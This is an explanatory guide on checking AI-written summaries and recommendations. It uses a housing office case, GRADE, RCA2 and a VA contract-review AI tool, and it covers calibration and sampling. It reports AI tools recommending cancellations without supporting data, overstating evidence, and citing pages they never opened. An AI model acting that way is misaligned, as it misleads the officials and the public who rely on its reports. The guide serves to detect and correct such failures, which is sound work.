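All six have to be true. If each had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all were true would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. So a recommendation can be weak even if every step sounds likely.

### The intake rule, premise by premise

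The office's dates settle the first premise. The second is still in doubt because the comparison with on-time applications gives a 95% range for the excess of zero to about 50.

A rule can only speed up documents that applicants could have sent earlier. A new housing office rule won't make an employer send an applicant's letter sooner. The rule also wouldn't help if the office had lost the documents, as in the earlier example of 90 late files. Excluding those files leaves 150 of the 240 late applications with missing documents. If the 15 excess cases are spread evenly among the 240, the rule could prevent about 9 of them.

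The rule might also improve the office's figures without helping anyone. The office had six weeks to decide application 1173, and the missing proof of income came on 29 March. Under the new rule, the office would not have accepted the application until that day, so the decision would have been due on 10 May. If the inspector had still come on 28 April, the office would still have decided on 2 May, but the decision would have counted as eight days early instead of 18 days late.

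The applicant could also end up worse off. The office booked the inspection while it was waiting for the proof of income. If it could book only after accepting the application, and the wait for an inspector stayed the same, the decision would come on 28 May. It would still be 18 days late, and the applicant would have waited 26 days longer.

The rule would also burden other applicants, because the office would have turned away 1,168 applications at the first attempt. If 5% of those applicants gave up, perhaps because they couldn't get a payslip, the office would lose about 58 applicants to prevent about 15 late decisions. If giving up were only as bad as getting a late decision, the harm would outweigh the benefit once more than about 1.3% (15 ÷ 1,168) dropped out. Giving up is probably much worse for a household that needs a home. A short trial could measure the real drop-out rate if the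 office recorded everyone it turned away.

Handovers look like a better target than missing documents. If both excess estimates are right, the office would have to prevent two or three handovers to avoid one late decision, compared with nearly 80 cases of missing documents. But case complexity may explain the handover figures, and nobody has yet counted the late decisions that more inspectors would prevent. The summary doesn't consider reducing handovers or adding inspectors.

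Finally, the law or the office's policy may require the office to accept incomplete applications. The files show that the office accepted them, but not whether it had to. The manager has to read the policy or ask a lawyer to find out.

### Good facts, unsupported advice

Suppose the manager corrects the summary to read: "Of the 400 late applications, 240 had missing documents, more than had any other problem. The office should require complete documents at intake." The first sentence is now true, and anyone can confirm it from the table of labels, but the correction adds no support for the recommendation.

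The same first sentence could be followed by "The office should ask for fewer documents" or "The office should remind applicants by text message". Either change would also reduce the number of missing documents. The count gives no reason to choose one of the three recommendations over the others, so the choice must be based on something else, such as what similar reports usually recommend.

### Rating the evidence separately from the advice

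People who write medical guidelines face the same problem, because a trial can show that a drug works without showing that patients should take it. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). More than 100 organisations, including the World Health Organization, have adopted it, according to an editorial in *United European Gastroenterology Journal*.

A GRADE panel makes two separate judgements. It first rates the certainty of the evidence for each important outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, a guideline on food allergy in children, describes the procedure. The starting level depends on the type of study. The panel lowers it for problems such as bias, conflicting results, imprecise estimates, or evidence that addresses a slightly different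 question. It can raise the level for a very large effect, for example.

The panel then decides whether to recommend the treatment, and how strongly. According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a strong recommendation requires that the desirable consequences clearly outweigh the undesirable ones. If the balance is less clear, the recommendation is conditional. The panel considers benefits, harms, burdens and what patients value, and for decisions about whole populations also cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity. It makes a strong recommendation from low-certainty evidence only in special circumstances. High-certainty evidence doesn't always justify a strong recommendation, because the panel can be sure of both a large benefit and a large harm.

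Labelling a recommendation as strong or conditional helps readers decide how to use it. The *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment* defines a strong recommendation as one that all or almost all informed people would follow, and a conditional recommendation as one that most would follow but a substantial number would not.

The evidence for the housing office's intake rule would rate very low. Comparisons of existing records normally start at low, and this evidence is also imprecise, because the estimate's range includes no effect, and indirect, because the files cover missing documents rather than a rule against them. Given the burden on applicants, a panel would probably make a conditional recommendation against the rule.

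GRADE panels also choose the smallest difference that patients would consider important. The manager could decide, before seeing any estimates, that a new rule is worth the trouble only if it prevents at least 40 late decisions a year. The estimate of 15 is well below that threshold.

### Grading the action itself

Hospitals use root cause analysis to find out why a patient was harmed. The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015) adds an "A" for action to the name, because an analysis does little good unless someone carries out its recommendations and measures the results. It also objects to the term "root cause" because harm usually has several contributing factors, and one remedy rarely addresses them all.

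The guidance grades actions by how much they rely on people remembering to do the right thing.

| Grade | Examples in RCA2 | Possible housing version |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Remove unnecessary steps; fit connectors that can't be joined the wrong way | Stop asking for documents the office already holds |
| Intermediate | Checklists, software alerts, more staff | An automatic reminder two days after an application arrives |
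| Weaker | New policies, training, warnings | A memo telling staff to require complete documents |

Review teams should propose at least one stronger or intermediate action each time. Weaker actions are often necessary, but they are unlikely to produce lasting improvement alone. This ranking of actions by strength comes from safety engineering, so it is a rule of thumb for a housing office.

The grade describes how reliably an action will take effect, not whether it is a good idea. An online form that rejects incomplete applications would be a stronger action than a memo because it doesn't rely on staff remembering the rule. But it would also more consistently exclude applicants who don't have a payslip.

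RCA2 requires at least one measure for every action. A process measure shows whether staff carried out the action, and an outcome measure shows whether it worked. For the intake rule, the share of applications that arrive complete would be a process measure. The outcome measure should be the time from an applicant's first attempt to the decision, because the rule would also move the official deadline. Under the guidance, the patients and staff involved can also comment on whether the proposed actions make sense. Review teams recommend the most effective actions they can think of, and senior leaders decide whether the benefit is worth the cost.

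### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, developed RCA2's ranking of actions by strength in 2001. In March 2025 the VA acquired an AI tool that produced recommendations directly from documents. ProPublica (2025), an investigative news organisation, obtained the tool's code and the contracts the tool had flagged for cancellation.

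Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in health care or government, wrote the first version on his second day at the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body then run by Elon Musk. A presidential order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and Lavingia said the VA had 90,000 of them.

The tool ran an older OpenAI model twice on the first 10,000 characters of each contract, about 2,500 words. The first pass extracted details such as the contract's number and total value. The second classified whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the department could cancel. The instructions were to spare direct patient care and to flag work that VA staff could do themselves. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

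Some of the errors concerned single facts. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Public databases already contained the correct values, and Lavingia said VA staff later fixed the errors.

Other errors were in premises that nobody could have checked against the opening pages. The model flagged more than 500 contracts because it judged that VA staff could easily take over the work, which depends on who works at the VA and how busy they are. Lavingia himself told ProPublica that the department couldn't hire people for such work because of a hiring freeze, and officials also aimed to cut around 80,000 jobs. Cary Coglianese, a law professor who studies governments' use of AI, added that contractors do some of these tasks more cheaply and that bringing the work in-house could draw staff away from patients.

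The instructions didn't define "core medical/benefits", and the model flagged several internet service contracts as too far removed from patient care. It also recommended cancelling a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. It had marked every field of that contract "not found" and based the recommendation on the assumption that the work was administrative.

ProPublica also found that every change made to the instructions in response to past errors dealt with the model flagging too few contracts. Correcting errors in only one direction tends to produce more errors in the other.

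Lavingia gave VA employees a list with the flagged contracts at the top. He said that the department ended no contract without human review, and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz called the review a "commonsense precedent". According to a later ProPublica report, he said that decisions followed careful reviews by several levels of staff and would not harm veterans' care.

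ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had cancelled. One paid for maintenance of a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments, and another for analysing blood samples in a research project. That overlap doesn't show that the tool caused the cancellations. The VA had announced 585 cancellations on 3 March, two weeks before Lavingia started, and said that the staff responsible could stop any cancellation that would harm services. Military Times (2025) reported claims that key staff had little or no say.

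The VA's inspector general later reviewed the wider campaign of cancellations and found that the department had ended contracts worth $1.1 billion, compared with the $120.9 billion it first reported (Oliverio, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*, 2026). According to the blog Bureaucracy Times, in *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), a list sent to Congress in July 2025 contained 1,667 contracts described as ended or ending, but the inspector general found only 366. Most of the others were orders that had reached their normal end, such as those for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps.

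Those orders would have ended without the campaign, so counting them overstated its effect. The housing manager would make the same mistake by attributing every on-time decision after the new rule to the rule.

Heckman's *VA’s contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (2026) reports that the inspector general also found that the contract reviews, though rushed, generally complied with the requirements for ending contracts. That supports the premise about authority, but it doesn't show whether the VA could do without a particular contract.

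### Testing whether the advice depends on the evidence

The model recommended cancelling the ceiling lift contract even though it had extracted no information about it. That was an accidental test, and the housing manager can run a similar one on purpose with three versions of the table of late and on-time applications. The first has the real figures, the second swaps the figures for missing documents and handovers, and the third has only the column headings. The manager asks the model for a recommendation 20 times with each version.

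Suppose the model recommends requiring complete documents at intake in 16 runs with the real figures, 15 with the swapped ones and 17 with the empty table. The advice is consistent, but it doesn't come from the office's figures. If the advice changes when the figures do, the model is at least using them. The manager would still have to find out whether applicants could comply with a new rule and how much of a burden it would be.

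A newer model could read a whole contract or every housing file. If the manager asked it to list its assumptions, the list might cover some of these questions. Someone would still have to give it information about the office's legal duties, staffing and budget.

### A form for recommendations

A recommendation is easier to check if it names the action and lists the office's assumptions and each premise with its evidence. For example, a recommendation for a different action could say that, for three months, one of the office's two teams will keep every application with the caseworker who opened it, unless that person leaves.

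| Premise relied on | Evidence | Assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Late decisions are a problem | 400 of 2,000 decisions came late | The recorded dates are right |
| Handovers cause some of them | 55.6% of applications with a handover ran late, against 16.5% without | Complexity doesn't explain the whole difference |
| The team can avoid handovers | None yet | Most handovers are a matter of choice |
| The benefit exceeds the cost | About 70 excess late cases a year across the office | Applications won't sit untouched while a caseworker is ill |
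| No better option is missing | Missing documents account for about 15 excess cases | More inspectors would cost more or help less |
| The office may do this | The manager already assigns applications | Staff contracts allow it |

The manager should add who will carry out the action, what they will measure and when. They could measure the share of late decisions in each team, counting complex and simple applications separately. No evidence is listed for avoiding handovers, which is a good reason to start with one team. Whoever approves the trial can also see that the assumption about complexity is the first one to question.

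## Wording that is stronger than the evidence

A sentence is overconfident when it is stronger than the evidence for it, even if every fact behind it is correct. The first sentence of the housing summary would read the same whether the manager had compared every late application with the on-time ones or nobody had checked anything.

A model can overstate the evidence by dropping a doubt that a record contains. For example, a caseworker writes that a letter "possibly went to the old address", and the model writes that it did. The model can also draw too strong a conclusion from records that contain no doubt. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) calls a claim smoothed when it is drawn from several pieces of evidence, some of which support at least part of it, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole allows. "Missing documents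 are the leading cause" is an example. The late files support the part about how often documents are missing, but the on-time files undermine the part about cause.

### Forms of overstatement

| Form | What the files show | Overstated version |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped qualifier | "Payslip may be in the wrong inbox" | The payslip was in the wrong inbox |
| "Most" without a count | 45 of 100 checked applicants sent a document late | Most applicants send documents late |
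| General present tense | 240 of 400 late applications had missing documents | Late applications lack documents |
| Causal verb | Handovers were more common in late applications | Handovers delay decisions |
| Option turned into a duty | One caseworker suggested a checklist | The office must introduce a checklist |

It is easy to overlook that the present tense can extend a claim beyond the records. "Had missing documents" covers the applications that somebody examined, while "lack documents" also covers next year's. Without a number, the sentence is what linguists call a generic. "Children like sweets" could mean some, most or all children, and a reader of the housing summary similarly has to guess how many applications lack documents.

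Summaries of interviews can lose doubts that people express informally. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that shortening the transcripts added some formal hedges but removed more conversational ones. A summary could turn an applicant's "I think I sent it in March, or thereabouts" into a firm date.

### Calibration

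Wording is calibrated if statements prove right as often as their wording implies. Suppose the housing office has checked 100 statements from earlier summaries, and its staff take a statement with no hedge to be 99% certain and "probably" to mean 70%.

| Wording | Statements | Right | Share right | Certainty that staff assume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ("is", "are") | 40 | 28 | 70% | 99% |
| "Probably" | 60 | 42 | 70% | 70% |

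"Probably" is perfectly calibrated here, and the flat wording is badly overconfident. A common measure averages the gaps, giving more weight to the wording that occurs more often:

calibration error = sum of (share of statements × gap between assumed certainty and share right)

This gives 0.4 × 0.29 + 0.6 × 0, or about 0.12.

The office could bring the error down to zero by putting "probably" in front of all 100 statements, but staff still couldn't tell which 30 are wrong. For that, the wording has to discriminate, meaning that it is firmer for right statements than for wrong ones. Statisticians measure this as the chance that a randomly chosen right statement is worded more firmly than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect score is 1, and the office's summaries score exactly 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

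A summary can be faithful to the case file and still be poorly calibrated. If a caseworker was certain but wrong, a summary that repeats that certainty is overconfident.

### Summaries of scientific papers

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) is the best-known test of overstatement. It checked 4,900 summaries, written by ten models, of scientific abstracts and articles for three kinds of broad claim: generics, results in the present tense, and recommendations. One abstract reported that its results supported a Mediterranean diet for certain heart patients, but the summary said that the diet "should be considered".

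DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did worst, overgeneralising in 26–73% of cases, depending on the prompt. These percentages are net increases. For example, 20 of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad claim and 89 of LLaMA's summaries of them did, so LLaMA's figure is 69%. Summaries by the Claude models in the study did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in how often they made broad claims.

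Peters and Chin-Yee also compared summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad claim, that odds ratio would mean about 68% of the models' summaries did, which is a little over twice the experts' share, not 4.85 times.

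Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad claim compared with a plain request. DeepSeek's rate rose from 26% to 67%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11% to 4%. The prompt didn't mention numbers, tense or scope, which may be why it didn't help most models.

### Is an abstract a fair baseline?

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that the study measures how far summaries depart from unusually cautious texts. Researchers keep abstracts short and defensible, and save the wider meaning of their results for the discussion section. Readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation, so a broader claim may be a reasonable inference. Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the broader claims were warranted, and they acknowledge that some are useful.

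The baseline depends heavily on convention. In the study's own counts, only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad claim, compared with 88 of the 100 from general science journals. The comparison with *NEJM Journal Watch* partly answers this objection, because its experts were also writing summaries and stayed close to the articles. However, they were specialists writing for other specialists, and a press office might have broadened the claims much more.

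The housing manager also wants to generalise somewhat from the records, because the office can only change how it handles future applications. But the manager should be the one to judge whether next year's applications will resemble this year's, and can't do so if the summary has replaced "240 of 400" with a general rule.

### Newer models

In an informal test of one text, Grawitch tried the study's prompts on the study's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the same broad claims did not reliably appear. Larger studies from 2026 show that the problem remains, though they measure it differently.

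Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged which version sounded more certain. People disagree a lot about such comparisons, but GPT-5.4-mini's judgments were closer to the average view of 129 people than a typical individual's were. Certainty changed in 37.5–75% of the scientific rewrites and 12.5–38% of the medical ones. Most models raised it 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

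Larger models were not consistently better. GPT-5.4 made radiology sentences more certain in 16% of cases and less certain in about 3%. But when it rewrote scientific findings as news, it made them more certain in 15% of cases and less certain in 31%.

Repeated rewriting made the problem worse in the medical texts. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An office that summarises each file and then summarises the summaries takes a similar risk. But when models reworked whole radiology reports, certainty changed in only 2–5% of the sentences, a measurement that Belem and colleagues have not fully validated.

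Radiology reports, like casework files, describe a particular person. But none of these studies used administrative records, so an office would have to measure the rate in its own summaries.

The housing summary's main problem is the conclusion it draws from many files. Singha Roy and colleagues ran the closest test of this problem, using reports by seven AI research systems that search for and cite sources. A judge model compared each main conclusion with the full text of the cited documents. For every system, at least 22% of the conclusions were materially stronger than the evidence, and for Gemini Deep Research the figure was 85–93%. The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's verdicts of material overstatement.

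The systems often cited pages they had not opened. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%, and both relied on search results for the rest. Singha Roy and colleagues then gave these two models the full documents, instructions to match claims to the evidence, or both.

| Material given to the model | Luna: overstated conclusions | Sonnet 5: overstated conclusions |
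|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Instructions can therefore help, but they work best when the model is also given the evidence. Belem and colleagues also got a partial improvement by telling models to preserve the original certainty. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, but around 40% of the rewrites still contained one or the other.

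Another possible remedy is to lower the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the lowest setting cut the odds of a broad claim by 76%. But Belem and colleagues found that lowering the temperature made changes in certainty more common, mostly toward greater certainty. An office should test this remedy before relying on it.

### How the question affects the caution of the answer

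Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models six sets of business figures that were too weak to show a cause. In one set, firms that had adopted AI had lower labour costs, but they also differed from other firms in size and industry. Okumura asked each model to examine the figures academically and, in a separate prompt, to give management advice. An answer counted as cautious if it named a specific problem, such as another factor that could explain the difference.

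Each model gave cautious answers 92–100% of the time when the request was academic, but only 7–18% of the time when it asked for advice. Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the prompt asked "How should we judge this?" In the other five scenarios, which asked for a proposal or an explanation for a meeting, only 1 of 200 answers was cautious.

After a one-line request to reconsider the judgement "from the perspective of causal relationships", 73–100% of each model's answers were cautious. But the evidence was weak in all six scenarios, so caution was always correct. The experiment can't show whether the same request would also produce cautious answers about a well-supported cause.

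The housing manager asked why decisions run late, which assumes that the files contain the reason. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed that models asked which of two methods looks more promising similarly dropped qualifications to justify a choice. The manager could instead ask how often each problem occurs in late and on-time applications, and ask for options only after checking the answer.

### Effects on readers

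A summary's wording can affect what people do. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that AI summaries of news interviews and product reviews changed the original's sentiment in about 26% of cases. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a test with 70 people in which those who read an AI summary of a review said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the original review.

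Both sources describe this as people being "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points. The researchers also chose summaries with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, so the test shows the effect a distorted summary can have, not the effect of a typical one. In an earlier version of the study, the most common change in product reviews was from positive to neutral. Most of the models were small or old.

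In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested certainty rather than sentiment. They showed 301 people answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o for exam or trivia questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. On the exam questions, people generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. When people saw the models' usual explanations, their ratings also barely separated right answers from wrong ones, scoring about 0.59–0.60 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing.

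Longer explanations raised people's confidence but didn't make them better at spotting wrong answers. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered confidence, so readers notice hedges. When the firmness of the wording matched the probability the model internally assigned to its answer, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Numbered lists and headings may also add authority, but Steyvers and colleagues varied only length and expressions of uncertainty. A numbered list looks like a ranking even if the model put the items in no particular order, and it suggests that nothing is missing. The heading "Root causes" presents everything below it as a cause, even if no sentence states that. The housing office could test this by giving half its caseworkers a summary in plain paragraphs and the other half the same sentences as a numbered list, then asking how sure they are of each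 point.

### Asking the model how sure it is

The manager might ask the model for its confidence that missing documents are the leading cause. An answer of "90%" may not be based on any record of how often the model's earlier rankings were correct.

*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Harsha and colleagues in which models' stated confidence averaged 94%, regardless of how good their explanations were. Newer models may do better, but an office can't assume they do.

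A model's internal probabilities give some indication of which of its answers are wrong. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, they scored 0.75–0.78 at separating right answers from wrong ones, well above the score of people who read the explanations. But the study tested single answers to short questions, while a ranking of causes depends on hundreds of labels and a comparison. The Department for Transport also found that its models' confidence was close to certainty even for labels that reviewers rejected.

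An office that wants to use a model's stated confidence should test it first. Staff can record its confidence in each of 100 statements, check the statements against the files, and fill in a table like the one in the calibration example. If the statements marked 90% are right 70% of the time, staff should read "90%" as 70%.

### A scale for wording

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts also have to express uncertainty to people who will act on their findings, and both groups assign probability ranges to words. In reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. US intelligence analysts use "likely" for 55–80% and "very likely" for 80–95%. Because the two scales differ, a report has to include the one it uses. Both groups rate the quality of the evidence separately from the probability.

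A housing office rarely has a probability to report, but it could tie its wording to its counts and its list of completed checks.

| Wording | Required before the office uses it |
|---|---|
| "240 of 400 files record…" | A stored label for each file, and a human check of a random sample |
| "Most" | A count above half, printed next to the word |
| "The most common recorded problem" | A human check of every label, or first place in at least 95% of resamples |
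| "More common in late applications" | A comparison with on-time files, with a 95% range for the risk ratio entirely above 1 |
| "Probably makes decisions late" | The same difference among similar cases, with dates showing that the problem came before the delay |
| "Reduces late decisions" | A trial that measured the reduction |
| "The office could…" | A list of the premises, including the untested ones |
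| "The office should…" | A decision by the responsible manager that the benefit justifies the cost and that the office has the authority |

The thresholds are a starting point. If the office later finds that fewer than two-thirds of its "probably" statements were right, it should require stronger evidence before using the word.

The scale should also stop staff from hedging what they know. If caseworkers have checked all 400 late files, "missing documents may appear in many late applications" is too weak, and the summary should give the number of files with missing documents.

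The manager can include the scale and the table of labels in the instructions to the model, but someone still has to check the summary. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes six questions for this check. One is whether the summary leaves out words such as "may" or "suggests" from the source, and another is whether it turns a hypothesis into an established fact. These questions catch dropped hedges, but they don't catch a conclusion that is too strong when the files contain no hedges.

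### The housing summary, line by line

Suppose caseworkers have checked every label, so the counts from the comparison of late and on-time applications are exact.

| Original wording | Problem | Wording that the scale allows |
|---|---|---|
| "Missing documents are the leading cause of late decisions" | The count supports "most common". The range for the risk ratio includes 1, so the comparison doesn't support "cause" | Missing documents were the most common recorded problem |
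| "followed by caseworker handovers" | Second place is correct for frequency, but it hides the much larger difference between late and on-time applications | Handovers were more common in late applications |
| "The office should require complete documents at intake" | Nobody has tested the rule or weighed its cost | The office could require complete documents |

The full summary could then read:

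> Caseworkers checked the labels for all 2,000 closed applications. Missing documents were the most common recorded problem in late applications, affecting 240 of 400 (60%). But they were nearly as common in on-time applications, affecting 928 of 1,600 (58%), so the files don't show that missing documents made decisions late. Handovers were more common in late applications (25%) than in on-time ones (5%), though complex cases may explain some or all of the difference. The office could require complete documents at intake or try keeping each application with one caseworker, but it has tested neither.

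The new version is more than four times as long as the original, and results from Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the extra length could itself make readers more confident. If the manager has room for only one sentence, it could be "Missing documents were about as common in on-time applications as in late ones, but handovers were five times as common in late ones."

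## Sampling summaries against source records

An office can match its wording to its evidence only if someone has compared a sample of its summaries with the files. Suppose the housing office now has the model summarize each of its 2,000 closed applications separately. Staff don't have time to check them all, so the manager wants to estimate from a sample how many contain a serious error. Before anyone opens a file, the manager has to decide what the checkers will count.

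### Summaries, claims or records

If each summary contains 20 claims and each claim independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, about 33% of summaries will contain at least one wrong claim (1 − 0.98²⁰). The same summaries could therefore be correctly reported as 98% accurate, counting by claim, or as having errors in a third of cases, counting by summary.

Counting summaries shows a manager how many applicants an error could affect. Counting claims is better for comparing two models or finding which kinds of statement tend to go wrong. The unit is a fact in the file for omissions, and the file itself for a ranking across all 2,000 files.

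Errors in the same summary often have the same cause, such as the software cutting off the second half of the file. Checking 200 claims from 10 summaries is therefore less informative than checking one claim from each of 200 summaries.

effective number of claims = claims checked ÷ (1 + (claims per summary − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if errors occur independently, and 1 if the claims in a summary are always either all correct or all wrong. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 200 claims from 10 summaries give about as much information as 69 independent claims.

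### Choosing the files

Staff often call a quality check a dip sample, which means only that someone pulled a small number of cases. They may have picked the cases at random or taken the easiest ones to reach. In a random sample, chance alone determines the selection, and every file has a known probability of being chosen. The manager can number the applications in the case system and have a spreadsheet draw 200 of the numbers. Sampling from a list of finished summaries would be worse, because the list leaves out any file the model failed to summarise.

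A checker who can't find a file should record it as missing on the form. Replacing it with another file would bias the sample towards tidy records.

A simple random sample may include very few of the cases that matter most. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 applicants are fleeing violence. A sample of 200 would include about 10 of them, too few to estimate a failure rate. The manager can instead draw 60 files at random from that group and 140 from the rest.

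| Group | Summaries | Checked | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants fleeing violence | 100 | 60 | 12 | 20% |
| All other applicants | 1,900 | 140 | 7 | 5% |

To get the rate for the whole office, the manager weights each group by its size:

overall rate = sum of (group's share of all summaries × group's failure rate)

Weighting each group's failure rate by its share of the files gives an overall rate of 0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 5%, or 5.75%. Dividing the 19 failures by the 200 checks would give 9.5%, which is too high because the sample includes extra files from the group with the higher failure rate. The separate rates may matter more than the overall one, since the office could keep using the summaries for most applicants and stop using them for people fleeing violence.

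Checkers should also read summaries that caseworkers complained about or software flagged, but they should leave those results out of the estimate because those summaries were chosen for looking wrong.

### A marking form fixed in advance

People who decide what counts as a failure while they read may become stricter or more lenient, so the form should define the errors, their severity and the rule for failing before the check begins.

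The Home Office has such a scale for asylum decisions written by people. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the borders inspector (Tuckett, 2026), gives the scale's rules and the scores for about 3,000 routinely sampled decisions in the year to October 2025.

| Score | Rule | Counts as | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 20% minor errors | Satisfactory | 39% |
| 2 | 20% or more minor errors | Satisfactory | 15% |
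| 3 | At least one significant error | Unsatisfactory | 23% |
| 4 | At least one fail error, outcome probably correct | Unsatisfactory | 18% |
| 5 | At least one fail error, and either the outcome is probably wrong or the error concerns a special policy such as safeguarding | Unsatisfactory | 6% |

A significant error is one that needs attention because of "serious weaknesses or omissions". A decision that leaves out something important can therefore be unsatisfactory even if everything in it is true.

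The failure rate also depends on which scores an office counts as failures. Officials have proposed describing decisions with scores of 3 and 4 publicly as "correct decisions with errors". If readers then counted only score 5 as a failure, the rate would drop from 46% to 6%.

An office should standardize the calculation as well as the form. Tuckett's inspectors found that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's analysis gave 62% for the same period. Nobody could reconcile the two figures. With about 3,000 decisions, chance alone would move such a figure by less than two percentage points.

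The housing office's form could be much shorter.

1. Does the summary include every fact on the office's list of required contents, such as who held the file?
2. Does the file support each claim, stated or implied?
3. Would correcting any error affect a decision?

A summary would fail if it lacked any required fact or if the answer to question 3 were yes. The checkers should try the form on ten practice summaries, rewrite any question they interpret differently from each other, and then make no further changes to the form. The practice summaries don't count towards the result.

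### Two independent markers

If two people mark the same summary without seeing each other's answers, the office can measure how often they disagree, and a third person can settle the differences. It can also estimate how many errors both of them missed:

estimated total errors = (errors found by A × errors found by B) ÷ errors found by both

Suppose marker A finds 16 serious errors, marker B finds 15, and 12 are the same. Together they have found 19 different errors. The formula estimates a total of 20, which would mean they missed about one. But the formula assumes that A and B miss errors independently. If a summary omits a fact from page 40 of the record, both markers are likely to miss the omission, so the true number missed is probably higher.

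If the office can't have two people mark the whole sample, a second person can mark a random quarter of it. That quarter has to include summaries that passed, because an office that rechecks only failures can't find out that the first marker was too lenient.

The checkers themselves may be unreliable. At the Home Office, senior caseworkers are supposed to check the work of the technical specialists who assess asylum decisions. Tuckett reports that some units weren't doing these checks and that only 38% of the assessments of decisions at this second level were satisfactory in the year to October 2025.

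### How many summaries to check

How many summaries to check depends on whether the manager wants to rule out a high error rate, find an example of an error, or estimate the error rate.

Suppose the checkers read n summaries and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with it is the one that gives a 5% chance:

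(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p is about 3 ÷ n

If a check of n summaries finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − p is about −p when the error rate p is small. Finding no errors in 30 summaries is therefore compatible with an error rate of up to about 10%, or 200 of the 2,000 housing summaries. Finding none in 300 lowers the limit to about 1%.

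The same formula gives the number of checks needed to include a wrong summary. If 5% of the summaries are wrong, 59 checks give a 95% chance of including at least one of them, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If markers notice only 80% of errors, the rate they can detect is 4%, and the manager needs 74 checks for the same chance of finding one.

Estimating a rate takes more work:

number to check = 1.96² × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ margin²

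The 1.96 is the standard multiplier for 95% confidence. For a rate of about 10% and a margin of five percentage points either way, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or about 138 checks. Halving the margin requires four times as many, about 553. The manager has to estimate the rate beforehand, and a pilot of 30 summaries is usually enough.

### Why the share checked matters so little

A bigger collection doesn't need a proportionally bigger sample, because the formula for estimating a rate doesn't include the size of the collection. This relies on random selection, just as a cook can judge the salt in a pot of any size from one spoonful only after stirring the soup.

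The size of the collection affects the margin of error only when the checkers read a large part of it, because fewer summaries are then left unchecked. The margins below are for a failure rate of 10%.

| Summaries in total | Number checked | Share checked | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 50% | 2.9 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 3.9 |
| 70,000 | 200 | 0.3% | 4.2 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1% | About 13 |
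| 70,000 | 700 | 1% | 2.2 |

Checking 200 summaries is nearly as informative for 70,000 cases as for 2,000. Under a rule such as "check 1%", an office with 2,000 cases would check only 20, which gives it almost no information, while an office with 70,000 would check 700, which may be more than it needs. The Home Office routinely checks a percentage of asylum decisions made by people, and has cut it from 3.5% to 2%. That still means thousands of checks nationally, but a small unit may get too few to judge its own work.

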